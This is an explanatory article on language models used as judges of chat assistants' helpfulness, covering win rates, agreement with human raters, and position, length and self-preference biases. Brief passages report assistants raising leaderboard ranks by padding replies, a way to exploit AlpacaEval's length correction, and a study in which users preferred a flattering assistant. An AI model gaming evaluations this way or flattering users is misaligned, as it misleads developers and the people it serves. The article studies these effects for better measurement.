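# Language models as judges of helpfulness: single-turn scores and what they miss in conversation

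## What does a judge model's helpfulness score measure?

A judge model is a large language model that a developer prompts to score or compare other models' replies. Researchers usually call this method "LLM-as-a-judge". In the simplest form, a developer sends a chat assistant one message, then gives the message and the assistant's single reply to the judge model, which scores the reply for helpfulness. Developers average these scores to rank assistants on leaderboards, to check new models before release, and to reward models in training.

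The method spread in 2023, when companies needed a way to grade their new chat assistants. Exam-style benchmarks such as MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge, barely separated a chat assistant from the raw model it was built on. Older automatic measures, which count the words a reply shares with a model answer, work badly on requests that have many good answers, and human graders are slow and expensive. GPT-4 was faster and cheaper, and it agreed with human graders about as often as they agreed with one another. In *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena*, Zheng, Chiang and colleagues (2023) compared a small open model, LLaMA-7B, with a version trained on about 3,000 good conversations. The trained version scored 37.3 on MMLU, up from 35.2, while its score from GPT-4 rose from 2.74 to 5.95 out of 10. It is less clear what those extra three points consisted of. Zheng and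 colleagues wrote that the conversations had taught the small model a style that GPT-4, and approximately people, preferred.

### From one reply to a win rate

Suppose a tenant writes, "My landlord still has my deposit. Write me an email asking for it back." Two assistants reply. Reply A is a 250-word formal letter that demands payment within 14 days "as the law requires" and threatens a court claim, with blanks for the address and the amount. Reply B is a polite five-sentence email with the same blanks and a date for payment. Below the email, the assistant asks where the tenant rents and when the tenancy ended, both of which may affect the legal deadline.

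The developer pastes the request and the two replies into a judge prompt. Zheng and colleagues instructed their judge model to act impartially and to consider "helpfulness, relevance, accuracy, depth, creativity, and level of detail". It had to write a short explanation and finish with A or B for the better reply, or C for a tie. Such a prompt contains no information about the tenant beyond the request, or about what the landlord did next.

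Some judge models return a probability instead of a letter. AlpacaEval, which Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues (2024) describe in *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval*, works this way. It consists of 805 single instructions, chosen to resemble what people typed into the web demo of Alpaca, an early open assistant. For each instruction the assistant under test writes one reply and a fixed baseline model, GPT-4 Turbo, writes another. A judge built on GPT-4 Turbo then outputs the probability that the tested assistant's reply is the better one. The win rate of model m over baseline b is 100 times the mean of these probabilities:

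win rate(m, b) = 100 × (p₁ + p₂ + … + p_N) / N

Suppose the tested assistant wrote reply A and the baseline wrote reply B, and we add four more requests with invented probabilities.

| Request | Probability that the tested assistant's reply is better |
|---|---|
| Email about the deposit | 0.80 |
| Explain compound interest to a child | 0.55 |
| Find the bug in a short program | 0.30 |
| Plan three days in Lisbon | 0.95 |
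| Summarise a news article | 0.60 |

The five probabilities add up to 3.20, so their mean is 0.64 and the win rate is 64. Counting each request as a win or a loss would instead give four out of five, or 80. Swapping the two models' roles would give 36, and comparing a baseline with itself gives 50. A win rate measures only relative quality, so it could still be 64 if both assistants had written five poor replies. The average also gives a request for a Lisbon itinerary the same weight as one about a deposit that may be worth a month's rent.

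### Utility and its stand-ins

The utility of a reply, or of a whole conversation, is how far it helps the person get what they wanted, which for the tenant was the money. Nobody can observe utility during grading, so evaluators measure something else instead.

Evaluators can ask which reply the user prefers at first sight. The tenant may well pick A, which sounds like a lawyer's letter. They can also ask an expert. A housing lawyer might pick B, knowing that a 14-day deadline applies only in some places. Or they can wait to see whether the deposit arrives. This comes closest to measuring utility, though the landlord may have been about to pay anyway.

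A judge model's task is to predict what a person would prefer on reading the replies. Dubois and colleagues define the judge as approximating the label that a human annotator would give after seeing the instruction and the two replies. In *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions*, a paper on the training of GPT-5, Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues (2025) had a model grade "perceived usefulness relative to the user's stated goal". The score reflects expert opinion only where experts supply the labels or the criteria. Zheng and colleagues, for example, compared GPT-4's judgments with those of 58 people, mostly graduate students, whom they considered more skilled than the average crowd worker.

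Zheng and colleagues called human preferences "a direct measure of a chatbot's utility". Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) argue in *RLHS* that in many settings utility depends on what the user does after reading the text, and so is not a property of the text itself. They tested this with 200 people in a staged online shop. Each participant had a requirement, such as a television with 8K resolution, and had to ask a chatbot about product features that the shop concealed. Participants then decided whether to buy and rated the chatbot from 1 to 5. Those who bought a product then learned whether it met their requirement, and everyone rated the chatbot again.

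Liang and colleagues used two versions of Llama-3-8B as the chatbot, one trained on feedback given straight after the chat and the other on feedback given after a simulated outcome. Participants' immediate ratings were nearly equal, at 3.74 and 3.69. On the second rating, the version trained on immediate feedback fell to 2.65, while the other stood at 3.71. The researchers also computed a utility for each purchase, which was −1 for a product that failed the requirement, 0 for no purchase, and up to 1 for the cheapest product that met it. The average was −0.16 for the version trained on immediate feedback and 0.43 for the other. The shop was artificial, the chatbot's replies were generated beforehand, and the model was small even for 2024. The experiment therefore shows that immediate ratings can miss a difference like this, but not how large the difference would be in ordinary use.

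Users can also prefer an assistant that they don't find the most useful. In an experiment in *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026), 500 people talked briefly with three assistants: one sycophantic (flattering and quick to agree), one neutral and one challenging. When asked which they would most want to keep talking to, 54.6% chose the sycophantic one. They were especially likely to say that it understood them best, but no more likely than the other participants to say that their choice gave the most useful advice.

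### Four judging formats

In a pairwise comparison, as with A and B above, the judge model sees both replies together, which helps with small differences. Comparing every assistant with every other takes 45 pairs for 10 assistants and 4,950 for 100. Comparing each one with a fixed baseline, as AlpacaEval does, avoids this growth. Trivial differences also count for more in a side-by-side comparison. In *Pairwise or Pointwise?*, Tripathi, Wadhwa and colleagues (2025) rewrote the losing reply of a pair to sound more assertive, wordier or more flattering. Four open judge models then reversed their preference in about 35% of pairwise comparisons, against 9% when they scored each reply alone.

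A pointwise score is a number for a single reply. With one prompt, from *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* (2026), the judge model gives a whole number from 0 to 100 for helpfulness, accuracy, clarity and completeness together. Each reply needs only one call to the judge model, so adding a hundredth assistant takes no more calls than adding a second. But replies of slightly different quality often get the same number. Zheng and colleagues also expected absolute scores to shift more than pairwise verdicts when a developer replaces the judge model.

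People's absolute standards shift too. In *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier*, Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026) studied 1.26 million blind votes, cast from May 2023 to August 2024, on pairs of models that had not changed. The share of votes for "both are bad" rose by 1.71 percentage points a month. In 2024 that share was still rising, but the stronger model's share of the votes that picked a winner stayed flat. A judge model with frozen weights would not grow pickier, but the people whose ratings developers check it against might.

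For questions with a right answer, developers can add a reference answer to the judge prompt. Zheng and colleagues gave GPT-4 pairs of answers to ten maths questions, in both orders, and in 14 of 20 cases it accepted a wrong answer as correct. When they told it to solve the problem first, the failures fell to 6. When they had it solve the problem in a separate call and pasted that solution in as the reference, they fell to 3. GPT-4 could often solve the problems, but the wrong answers in the prompt had misled it. A reference is of little use for the deposit email because a good email can take many forms, and a judge model that compared every email with one reference would give lower scores to other good ones.

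Grading against a rubric splits the verdict into separate criteria. In the version that Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) set out in *From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility*, each criterion k has a weight w_k, and the judge model decides whether the reply meets it (z_k = 1) or not (z_k = 0):

score = Σ w_k z_k / Σ max(w_k, 0)

The denominator is the sum of the positive weights only, so a criterion with a negative weight works as a penalty. A housing lawyer might write four criteria for the deposit email: it asks clearly for the money (weight 3), it sets a date for payment (2), it leaves room for the address and the amount (1), and it states a legal deadline without knowing where the tenant lives (−2). Reply B gets 6/6, or 1.00. Reply A also meets the first three but incurs the penalty, so it gets 4/6, or 0.67. The pairwise comparison gave A a probability of 0.80, but B scores higher here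 because someone who knew about tenancies wrote the last criterion. The developer can also see where A lost points. However, a reply gets no credit for anything the rubric leaves out, such as B's two questions. Someone also has to write criteria for every prompt. One set of 402 prompts in *Autorubric* (2026) has an average of 7.44 criteria per prompt, all written by experts.

A single task can combine these formats. In *RealMath-Eval* (2026), the judge model gives a student's solution a pointwise score using a rubric and a reference answer.

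### Who writes the conversation

A single-turn test ends after one user message and one reply, so Reply B's questions go unanswered and the judge model has to estimate how useful they would have been. A fixed-history test starts from earlier turns written in advance, which might include Reply B's email and questions and the tenant's answer that the flat is in Scotland and the tenancy ended in March. The assistant writes the next reply, the test ends, and the judge model scores only that reply. In a live conversation test, a person or a simulated user (a language model playing the user) responds to each of the assistant's replies, so a good or bad question early on can affect every later turn.

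AlpacaEval is a single-turn test. MT-Bench, which Zheng and colleagues built, has two turns, but it is much closer to a fixed-history test than to a live one. Although the assistant writes its own first reply, the second user message is the same whatever that reply contained, and nobody responds to the second reply. In one question, the user requests a travel blog post about Hawaii and then asks for a rewrite in which every sentence starts with the letter A. The benchmark has 80 of these two-part questions, ten in each of eight categories such as writing, maths and roleplay. In the pointwise version, GPT-4 scores all 160 replies from 1 to 10, and the researchers report the average.

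Chatbot Arena, a public website now called Arena, collects its verdicts from people. A visitor types any request, two anonymous models answer side by side, and the visitor votes for one of them, for a tie or for "both are bad" before the site reveals their names. *Chatbot Arena* (Chiang, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) explains that the site uses pairwise votes because it is difficult to get so many different people to apply one grading scale. The site turns the votes into ratings with the Bradley–Terry model, in which each model m has a strength ξ_m and beats model m′ with probability 1 / (1 + e^(ξ_m′ − ξ_m)). A model that is stronger by 0.4 wins about 60% of the time. The site had gathered over 3 million votes by April 2025, according to *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025).

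Arena visitors can continue the conversation before they vote, but in the data up to January 2024 the average conversation had 1.3 turns, so most ended after a single exchange. Visitors also vote before they have had much chance to act on either answer. Dubois and colleagues treat Arena as the standard that AlpacaEval should approximate. This puts AlpacaEval's win rate two steps away from utility, because it estimates a vote that is itself a first impression.

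### Where the scores go

Leaderboards made these scores familiar, and companies now also use them when they release models. In the GPT-5 system card, a safety document released with the model, OpenAI reported "substantially higher overall helpfulness" from a new way of training the model to handle risky requests. To test this, Yuan and colleagues took about 9,000 safety-related prompts from ChatGPT traffic and generated four replies to each. A reasoning model graded helpfulness from 1 to 4, and only the replies it had graded safe counted. Human reviewers also took part in the evaluation.

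The same paper uses helpfulness as part of a training reward. Each reply gets a score h between 0 and 1 for helpfulness and a score s for compliance with the safety policy, and the reward is their product, h × s. A clearly unsafe reply has s = 0, so it gets no reward however helpful it is. Yuan and colleagues define h to include support for the user's "underlying well-being and goals", but the models that compute it receive only the prompt and the final reply.

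Rubric scores can also serve as training rewards, and the judge calls for a 50-step training run in *Autorubric* cost only about $12. But a more accurate judge does not reliably produce a better assistant. Zhang and colleagues trained small models with two kinds of verdict on each criterion, true-or-false and a rating from 0 to 10. The ratings gave the better result in 10 of 16 comparisons, as measured by rubric scores from another, larger judge model. They were not consistently more accurate than the true-or-false verdicts, but apparently helped because finer scores separate replies that a yes or no would leave tied.

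## How often do judge models agree with people?

Researchers usually defend judge models by citing their agreement with people, the share of cases in which both give the same verdict. The best-known figure, "over 80%", comes from the 2023 study by Zheng and colleagues that introduced MT-Bench, and it depends heavily on which votes they counted.

### Where "over 80%" comes from

Zheng and colleagues had six models answer MT-Bench's 80 two-part questions. The models ranged from GPT-4 to LLaMA-13B, which had no chat training. Fifty-eight labellers each compared pairs of answers to at least 20 randomly chosen questions, casting about 3,000 votes in total. GPT-4 judged every pair twice, with the order of the answers swapped the second time, and the researchers recorded a tie if its two verdicts conflicted.

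On first-turn answers, GPT-4 agreed with a human labeller in 85% of cases, and two labellers agreed with each other in 81%. Both figures exclude ties, including those recorded when GPT-4 gave conflicting verdicts. This left 859 of 1,343 votes for comparing GPT-4 with the labellers. With ties included, GPT-4 and a labeller agreed in 66% of cases, and two labellers in 63%. GPT-4 and the labellers therefore agreed on only about a third of the 484 excluded votes.

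Leaving out ties can also make judges look more alike than they are. Zheng and colleagues tried three judge models on about 3,000 single-turn votes from Chatbot Arena, with these results:

| Judge model | Agreement with voters, all votes | Agreement, ties left out | Votes remaining |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 64% | 87% | 1,944 |
| GPT-3.5 | 54% | 83% | 1,567 |
| Claude | 53% | 84% | 1,475 |

When ties are excluded, the three judge models are within four points of one another. When every vote is counted, GPT-4 is ten points ahead, because the other two more often called a tie or gave inconsistent verdicts. Excluding ties helps a judge that gives no firm verdict on the hard cases, because it is scored only on the easier ones.

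### Correcting for chance

Two judges who guess will still agree sometimes. If they choose evenly among A, B and a tie, they agree a third of the time, and without ties they agree half of the time. A standard correction measures how far the judges got from guessing towards perfect agreement:

corrected agreement = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Guessing scores 0 and perfect agreement scores 1. The first-turn results on MT-Bench then look like this:

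| Who agreed | Observed | Chance | Corrected |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 and a labeller, all votes | 66% | 33% | 0.49 |
| Two labellers, all votes | 63% | 33% | 0.45 |
| GPT-4 and a labeller, ties left out | 85% | 50% | 0.70 |
| Two labellers, ties left out | 81% | 50% | 0.62 |

When all votes are counted, GPT-4's agreement with the labellers was about halfway between chance and perfect agreement, and so was the labellers' agreement with each other. These estimates are slightly too high if fewer than a third of the verdicts were ties, because guessers who rarely call a tie agree more often by chance.

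In both halves of the table, GPT-4 agreed with labellers more often than labellers agreed with each other, but samples of this size can produce gaps of three or four points by chance. On second-turn answers, with ties included, two labellers agreed slightly more often (67%) than GPT-4 and a labeller did (66%). The 85% figure is also somewhat inflated because it excludes the pairs on which GPT-4 changed its verdict when the order changed, and those were probably the close ones. The results suggest that GPT-4 agreed with a labeller about as often as another labeller would have.

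### Close competitors are harder to judge

The 85% agreement rate is an average over pairs of models, some closely matched and others not. When Zheng and colleagues calculated agreement separately for each pair, it rose from about 70% where the two models had similar win rates to nearly 100% where one was far stronger.

When one model is much more capable than the other, one answer is usually plainly better. For example, when asked how the US central bank's bond purchases affect daily life, LLaMA-13B listed "increasing the money supply" three times with small variations. Vicuna-13B, a version of the same model with chat training, explained the effects on interest rates, prices and jobs, so almost anyone would choose its answer.

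Two judges can also agree often by chance when one model is much stronger than the other. If each judge independently prefers the stronger model's reply on 95% of prompts, they will agree on 0.95² + 0.05² = 90.5% of prompts. For two evenly matched models, the same calculation gives 50%, so an observed agreement of 70% is only 0.40 when corrected for chance.

Developers today mostly want to compare a new assistant with its predecessor or a close rival, so the 70% end of the range is the better guide for them. Agreement figures from studies with different sets of models aren't directly comparable, because adding one very weak model to a study will raise its average agreement without any change to the judge.

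### Agreement on replies and agreement on rankings

A leaderboard only has to put assistants in the right order, and a judge model can do that even when its agreement with people on single replies is mediocre.

Suppose we compare three assistants, X, Y and Z, with the same baseline on many prompts. People prefer X's reply to the baseline's on 70% of prompts, Y's on 60% and Z's on 50%. Judge 1 gives the opposite verdict to people on a random 30% of prompts, so its win rate for X is 0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 58%. Judge 2 agrees with people on every prompt for X and Z. But it is biased toward long replies, which Y writes, so on 15% of prompts it gives Y a win where people preferred the baseline.

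| | People | Judge 1 | Judge 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Win rate of X | 70% | 58% | 70% |
| Win rate of Y | 60% | 54% | 75% |
| Win rate of Z | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| Agreement with people on single verdicts | – | 70% | 95% |

Judge 1 gets 30% of its verdicts wrong but still ranks the three assistants correctly, because its mistakes affect them all equally. Judge 2 gets only 5% wrong but ranks the wrong assistant first, because its mistakes all favour that assistant. Using more prompts would not correct Judge 2's ranking.

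Random mistakes matter too, because they shrink X's lead over Y from ten points to four. They would shrink a true lead of two points to less than one, and with 805 prompts, the number in AlpacaEval, chance would often put Y ahead.

In Zheng and colleagues' study, win rates from the judge models closely followed win rates from people, for the six models on MT-Bench and for nine models on Chatbot Arena. But the models of 2023 differed greatly in strength. On MT-Bench coding questions, for example, GPT-4 had an average win rate of 56.3% and LLaMA-13B had 2.1%. A judge that ranks such models correctly may still misrank two that are nearly equal. Averaging over many verdicts also doesn't help a developer who uses a judge to choose the best of several replies to one prompt, because each choice depends on only a few verdicts.

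### The same judge, asked again

Researchers can easily measure how much of a judge model's error is random by having it compare the same pair of replies many times. Yagubyan (2026), in *The Coin Flip Judge?*, had two small OpenAI models, GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4.1-mini, compare 29 pairs 50 times each. On average, 13.6% of a judge's verdicts on a pair differed from its most common verdict on that pair.

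Consistency varied widely from pair to pair. GPT-4o-mini never changed its verdict on eight of the pairs, and GPT-4.1-mini never changed its verdict on ten. But each judge also had eight pairs on which more than a fifth of its verdicts differed from its most common one. The highest share was 56%, on a reasoning question. More than half could differ because the judge could also call a tie.

Yagubyan deliberately chose pairs of replies that were close in quality. When the judges scored the replies one at a time, the two sets averaged 9.3 and 9.4 out of 10. Pairs that differed more in quality would probably produce steadier verdicts. The order of the replies also changed at random between trials, so a judge that consistently favoured the first reply would seem to change its verdict.

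Developers can make a judge steadier by setting its temperature, which controls the randomness in its word choice, to zero. This cut the average from 13.3% to 2.8% for GPT-4o-mini and from 13.9% to 7.9% for GPT-4.1-mini. They can also repeat the comparison and take the majority verdict. At the normal temperature, a single verdict matched the majority of all 50 in 86.6% of cases. Reaching 90% took about three repeats, and reaching 95% took 11. The 15 least stable pairs needed 15 repeats to reach 90%.

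Even the majority of a judge's 50 verdicts can be wrong. The two judges' majority verdicts matched on 22 of the 29 pairs, or 76%, with a corrected agreement of 0.51. Yagubyan also rewrote the judge prompt without changing its meaning and tried both versions on ten pairs. The majority verdict changed in 5 of 20 cases. Some of those changes may be noise, since each majority came from only 20 trials and some pairs were nearly even. The study is small, and both judges are older models from one company, but its results suggest that developers should test a judge model and its prompt together, and retest them when either changes.

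Combining several judge models can help if they make different mistakes. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026), an audit of eight open models, measures how strongly the judges' errors are correlated, separately from each judge's accuracy. If all eight accepted the same confidently stated error, their vote would also be wrong, and their agreement would make the verdict look more reliable than it was.

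### Questions with a right answer

Human votes are a poor standard when the voters can't tell which answer is correct. In *JudgeBench*, Tan, Zhuang and colleagues (2024) argue that hurried crowd workers cannot reliably check a difficult proof or program, and may favour an answer because it sounds plausible or is longer. In their view, a judge should check first whether each reply follows the instruction, then whether it is correct, and consider style only if both replies pass. If someone asks for the capital of Spain, "Barcelona" is a better reply than "1+1=2", which is true but doesn't address the question. "Madrid" is better than "Barcelona" because it is correct, even if the wrong answer is better written.

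Tan and colleagues built a test for judge models that uses no human preferences. They took hard questions with known answers from college-level exams, logic puzzles, maths competitions and programming contests, and had GPT-4o answer each one several times. They kept the questions it got right on some attempts and wrong on others, and for each they paired a right answer with a wrong one. Because one model wrote both answers, they differ little in style. The test has 350 pairs: 154 on general knowledge, 98 on reasoning, 56 on maths and 42 on coding.

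Many strong judges, including GPT-4o, did only slightly better than guessing. GPT-4o was at a particular disadvantage because the test consists of questions that it answered unreliably itself. The scoring was also strict, since each judge saw every pair in both orders and conflicting verdicts counted as wrong. A judge that guessed at random each time would get only a quarter of the pairs right.

These results are from 2024, and the strongest models of 2026 solve such problems much more reliably. A judge that can solve a problem can compare both answers with its own solution, which is why a reference answer helped GPT-4 so much in Zheng and colleagues' maths test. But high agreement with people on everyday requests doesn't show that a judge can find subtle errors. GPT-4o was newer than the GPT-4 that agreed with labellers in 85% of cases, and it still often failed to identify which of two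 similar answers was wrong.

### When the experts disagree

Some tasks have no answer key, and only specialists can judge the results. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested whether models could predict which of two AI safety research proposals an experienced researcher would prefer. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 135 proposals for 45 prompts. Ten researchers scored the proposals from 1 to 5, with four researchers on each prompt.

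When two of the researchers had each scored the same two proposals, they initially preferred the same one 53% of the time, which is close to chance. The researchers then discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores. Discussion alone did not help, as overall agreement with researchers outside the pair was 49% afterwards. But agreement was 68% among the revised scores in which a researcher had strong confidence.

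Baig and colleagues built the test from these confident judgements, keeping only the 92 pairs whose scores differed by at least two points. They estimate that other researchers would agree with the labels on these pairs 77% of the time. The best model, Anthropic's Fable 5, agreed with them 60% of the time, and the worst did so 41% of the time. The margins of error were about ten points either way, so almost no model was clearly better than guessing. Anthropic's Opus 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol scored near chance, although they were among the strongest models on general tests of AI agents.

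Part of the problem was that the models applied the wrong criterion. The instructions asked both the judges and the models not to focus on how well a proposal answered its prompt, but 42% of the models' explanations relied on this when both proposals answered the same prompt. When Baig and colleagues removed the prompt, accuracy on the 18 same-prompt pairs rose by 17 percentage points. Fable 5 reached 69% accuracy on the 74 pairs whose proposals answered different prompts. A judge of helpfulness should normally reward a reply for answering the request, so relying on this criterion would do less harm in a test of chat assistants.

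The comparison with researchers was also uneven. In an online discussion of *TASTE*, a reader pointed out that only the researchers had talked over their verdicts with each other. A co-author agreed that it would be fairer to say that models did worse than pairs of researchers who had conferred. Another reader calculated that the researchers had spent only about ten minutes on each proposal, including the time they spent conferring.

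Baig and colleagues recorded the discussions and sorted the disagreements by cause. In 17% of cases one researcher had misread the proposal, in 6% both had found it confusing, and in 9% one did not know of relevant earlier work. More time or better writing could remove many of these disagreements. In another 23% the researchers had different expectations, such as how well a technique would work, which only an experiment could settle. In 21% they weighed importance, feasibility and novelty differently. There may be no correct verdict in those cases, so a judge model that disagrees with the label has not necessarily made a mistake.

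### Can a judge model be better than the people who check it?

The labels developers use to test judge models have the same weaknesses. A labeller may read the twentieth pair less carefully than the first, or pick the more polished answer without checking it. Standards also drift. Chen, Zheng and Zhu found that Arena's voters grew harsher on models that had not changed. So a judge model could in principle be more accurate than a typical labeller, because it doesn't get tired and may know more about the subject.

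A judge model can agree with people more often than they agree with one another. Suppose that for every pair of replies, 80% of people prefer the same one. Two people chosen at random agree on 0.8² + 0.2² = 68% of pairs, while a judge that always picks the majority's favourite agrees with a random person on 80%. This judge is more consistent than a single person but has no more insight than the majority.

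The same reasoning limits how often a judge can agree with individual labellers. If two labellers agree 81% of the time, a judge that always predicted the majority correctly would agree with a single labeller at most about 89% of the time. GPT-4's 85% was not far below that, although the two figures cover somewhat different votes. Part of the gap between GPT-4's score and 100% therefore comes from disagreement among the labellers.

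Agreement with labellers can't show that a judge is better than they are. If the judge detects a mistake that most labellers miss, its correct verdict counts as a disagreement. Zheng and colleagues showed labellers GPT-4's judgement when it differed from their own. The labellers found it reasonable in 75% of cases and were willing to change their vote in 34%. GPT-4 may have detected things they had missed, or a fluent explanation may persuade people whether or not it is right. One could test this by giving labellers who agreed with GPT-4 an equally fluent case for the opposite verdict and counting how many changed their vote.

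A stronger test would look only at the pairs on which the judge and the crowd disagree. Suppose there are 200 of these among 1,000 pairs. Experts decide each one without knowing which verdict came from the model, with enough time to check facts and run code. If they side with the judge on 120 pairs and with the crowd on 80, the judge was right on 40 more pairs, which makes it four percentage points more accurate across all 1,000. The other 800 pairs don't affect this difference because the judge and the crowd gave the same verdict on them. The test works only if the experts are reliable, and the researchers in *TASTE* often were not.

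Where experts are unreliable, results can be used as the standard instead. *TasteVal* (2026) compared how well AI systems and human experts chose research experiments, and scored both by what they achieved. Choosing one's own experiments is a different skill from judging other people's proposals, so a model could be good at one and bad at the other. For the tenant's email, the equivalent test would be to randomly give tenants reply A or reply B and compare how many in each group get their deposits back.

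## What sways a judge model besides helpfulness?

A judge model is biased if a feature that doesn't make a reply more helpful consistently pushes its verdicts in one direction. Zhou, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Toward robust LLM-based judges*, distinguish this from an ordinary error. A judge that accepts 7 as the square root of 36 has made an error, but one that accepts 7 only when the answer has neat headings is biased. Unlike random errors, a bias can rank the wrong assistant first no matter how many prompts the developer adds. Researchers measure a bias by changing one irrelevant feature, keeping everything else the same, and counting how many verdicts change.

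### The order of the replies

Zheng and colleagues had GPT-3.5 answer each opening question in MT-Bench twice, producing pairs of very similar answers. Three judge models then compared each pair in both orders. GPT-4 gave consistent verdicts on 65% of the pairs, favoured whichever answer came first on 30%, and favoured whichever came second on 5%. This lopsided split is evidence of position bias, because a judge guessing between near-equal answers would favour each position about equally often. GPT-3.5 was consistent on 46% of pairs and Claude on 24%. Claude's consistency rose to 56% when the researchers renamed the assistants, so it was partly reacting to the label "Assistant A".

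Position bias has nearly disappeared from the strongest judges. In *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?*, Lukassen, Weisser and Silbersdorff (2026) swapped the order of the replies in 439 pairs. They also sent the original prompts twice to measure how often verdicts changed on a plain repeat. After subtracting those changes, swapping changed 37 and 21 verdicts per 100 for the older judges GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4o, respectively, but at most 6 for five judges from 2026.

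*Judging the Judges* (Soumik, 2026) also found almost no position bias in five slightly older models, but it tested them on pairs of identical replies. In 2023, Zheng and colleagues' judges rated identical answers as ties but still showed a strong bias when the answers differed slightly. Lukassen and colleagues' result is therefore the better evidence.

Developers who switch to cheaper judges may bring back position bias. Lukassen and colleagues also tested eight typed decision models, which return a probability for each allowed answer without writing any text. These cost about a thirty-seventh as much as the 2026 judge models, but all eight had a position bias, even though every prompt included an instruction to ignore the order. Swapping the order of the answers changed up to 24% of verdicts. Nobody has established the cause. Zheng and colleagues suspected either the training data or the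 way language models read text from left to right.

The usual remedy for position bias is to judge each pair in both orders and record a tie if the verdicts conflict, which doubles the number of calls. If the judge returns probabilities, the developer can average the two results instead, so a reply that gets 0.80 when shown first and 0.60 when shown second ends up with 0.70. AlpacaEval randomises the order, which needs no extra calls and evens out the bias over many prompts, though any single verdict may still depend on the order. Zheng and colleagues also tried putting three sample judgements in the prompt. This raised GPT-4's consistency from 65% to 77.5% but made each call four times as expensive, and they weren't sure that it made the verdicts more accurate.

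### Longer replies

To test for length bias, Zheng and colleagues took 23 answers that contained a numbered list. They had GPT-4 reword each list without adding information, then inserted the reworded copy above the original, so a five-item list became a ten-item list with every point repeated. GPT-3.5 and Claude preferred the padded version in 91% of cases, and GPT-4 did so in 9%.

Dubois and colleagues corrected AlpacaEval scores for length bias after the judging. The benchmark's developers at first made no such correction, because people showed a similar preference for long replies in the data the developers examined. But once AlpacaEval became a public leaderboard, an assistant could raise its rank by writing longer replies. The correction estimates what the win rate would be if both models' replies were equally long.

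It starts with a logistic regression, a standard method for predicting a probability from several factors. For the tested model m, the baseline b and an instruction x, the predicted probability that the judge prefers m's reply is:

P = logistic[ (θ_m − θ_b) + φ × tanh(d / s) + (ψ_m − ψ_b) × γ_x ]

Here logistic(t) = 1 / (1 + e^(−t)), which turns any number into a probability and turns 0 into 50%. The three terms are:

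- **Model:** θ_m − θ_b is the general difference in quality between the two models.
- **Length:** d is the length of m's reply minus the length of b's, and s is the standard deviation of such differences. The coefficient φ measures how strongly the verdicts on m follow length. The tanh function levels off, so each additional paragraph counts for less than the one before.
- **Instruction:** γ_x measures how difficult the instruction is for the baseline, and ψ_m − ψ_b allows the gap between the models to vary with difficulty.

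Dubois and colleagues estimate the difficulty of each instruction from all the models on the leaderboard together. They fit the other coefficients separately for each model, so adding a new model doesn't change the old scores. They then set the length term to zero and average over the instructions:

controlled win rate = 100 × mean of logistic[ (θ_m − θ_b) + (ψ_m − ψ_b) × γ_x ]

Suppose two models are equally good on every instruction, so the model and instruction terms are zero. Suppose also that the length coefficient is 0.6 and the tested model's replies are longer by one standard deviation. Since tanh(1) is about 0.76, the length term is 0.6 × 0.76 = 0.46, and logistic(0.46) is about 61%. The longer replies win 61% of the time even though they are no better. Without the length term, the win rate is 50%. Doubling the difference in length would raise the uncorrected win rate only to 64%.

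Dubois and colleagues tested the correction by telling GPT-4 Turbo to be as concise or as detailed as possible. The baseline was the same model with neither instruction.

| Instruction to GPT-4 Turbo | Raw win rate | Controlled win rate |
|---|---|---|
| Be concise | 22.9% | 41.9% |
| None | 50.0% | 50.0% |
| Be detailed | 64.3% | 51.6% |

One sentence in the prompt could therefore move the raw win rate by 41 points, but the controlled rate by only 10. The control raised the win rate of Claude 3 Opus, whose replies were about a third shorter than the baseline's, from 29.0% to 40.4%. It also raised the leaderboard's rank correlation with Chatbot Arena from 0.94 to 0.98, although a gain of that size could be chance (p = 0.07).

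The correction takes almost no extra computation because it reuses verdicts that the judge has already given. But a developer could exploit it by shortening replies to the instructions that a model handles badly, so that the regression would attribute the losses to length. Dubois and colleagues therefore slightly penalise large values of φ, which makes the regression attribute losses to the model first.

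Judge models no longer all favour longer replies, and some now favour shorter ones. Soumik paired replies with versions about 2.8 times as long that contained no new facts. Llama 3.3-70B chose the longer version 44 percentage points more often than the shorter one, and Gemini 2.5 Pro did so by 40 points. GPT-4o was almost neutral, and Claude Sonnet 4 chose the shorter version 12 points more often. Lukassen and colleagues tested five judges from 2026, and all of them penalised padding so heavily that they rejected the better answer when it was the padded one. The regression can handle such a judge because φ can be negative, but simply subtracting points for length would make the bias worse.

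### A model's own replies

A judge model may score its own replies above other models' because its replies are better. GPT-4 was the strongest model in Zheng and colleagues' study, so even an impartial judge would have put it first. They therefore compared each judge model's verdicts with people's. GPT-4 gave itself a win rate about 10% higher than people did, and Claude gave itself one about 25% higher, but GPT-3.5 did not favour itself. GPT-4 and Claude also gave some other models higher win rates than people did, and the study had little data, so Zheng and colleagues could not say whether self-preference caused the differences.

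Suppose a judge prefers its own model's reply on 70% of prompts, and careful experts prefer the same model's reply on 65%. At most five percentage points of that 70% are excess, and some of those may come from length bias if the model writes long replies. Ideally, a researcher would change the author of a reply without changing anything else, but rewriting a reply in another model's style can easily change its quality.

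Questions with known answers avoid part of this problem. Suppose a judge sees 100 pairs in which its own model was right and a rival was wrong, and 100 in which the rival was right and its own model was wrong. If it picks the wrong answer 10 times in the first set and 25 times in the second, its mistakes favour its own model. It may find those wrong answers convincing because it would have made the same mistakes, rather than because it recognises its own style.

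Later studies of self-preference show no simple pattern. Panickssery, Bowman and Feng concluded in 2024 that models recognise and favour their own text. Soumik had judges compare answers written by Gemini and Claude, and found that they did not consistently prefer answers from their own model family. But the two models wrote their answers independently, so the answers may have differed in quality. Soumik also cites a 2026 study by Yang and colleagues, in which stronger judges did not reliably show less self-preference.

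A developer can avoid a judge's bias toward its own model family by choosing a judge from a family that isn't being tested. If every major family is on the leaderboard, the developer can have several judges vote, with one call to each, as long as the judges don't share the same preferences.

### Wrong answers that mislead the judge

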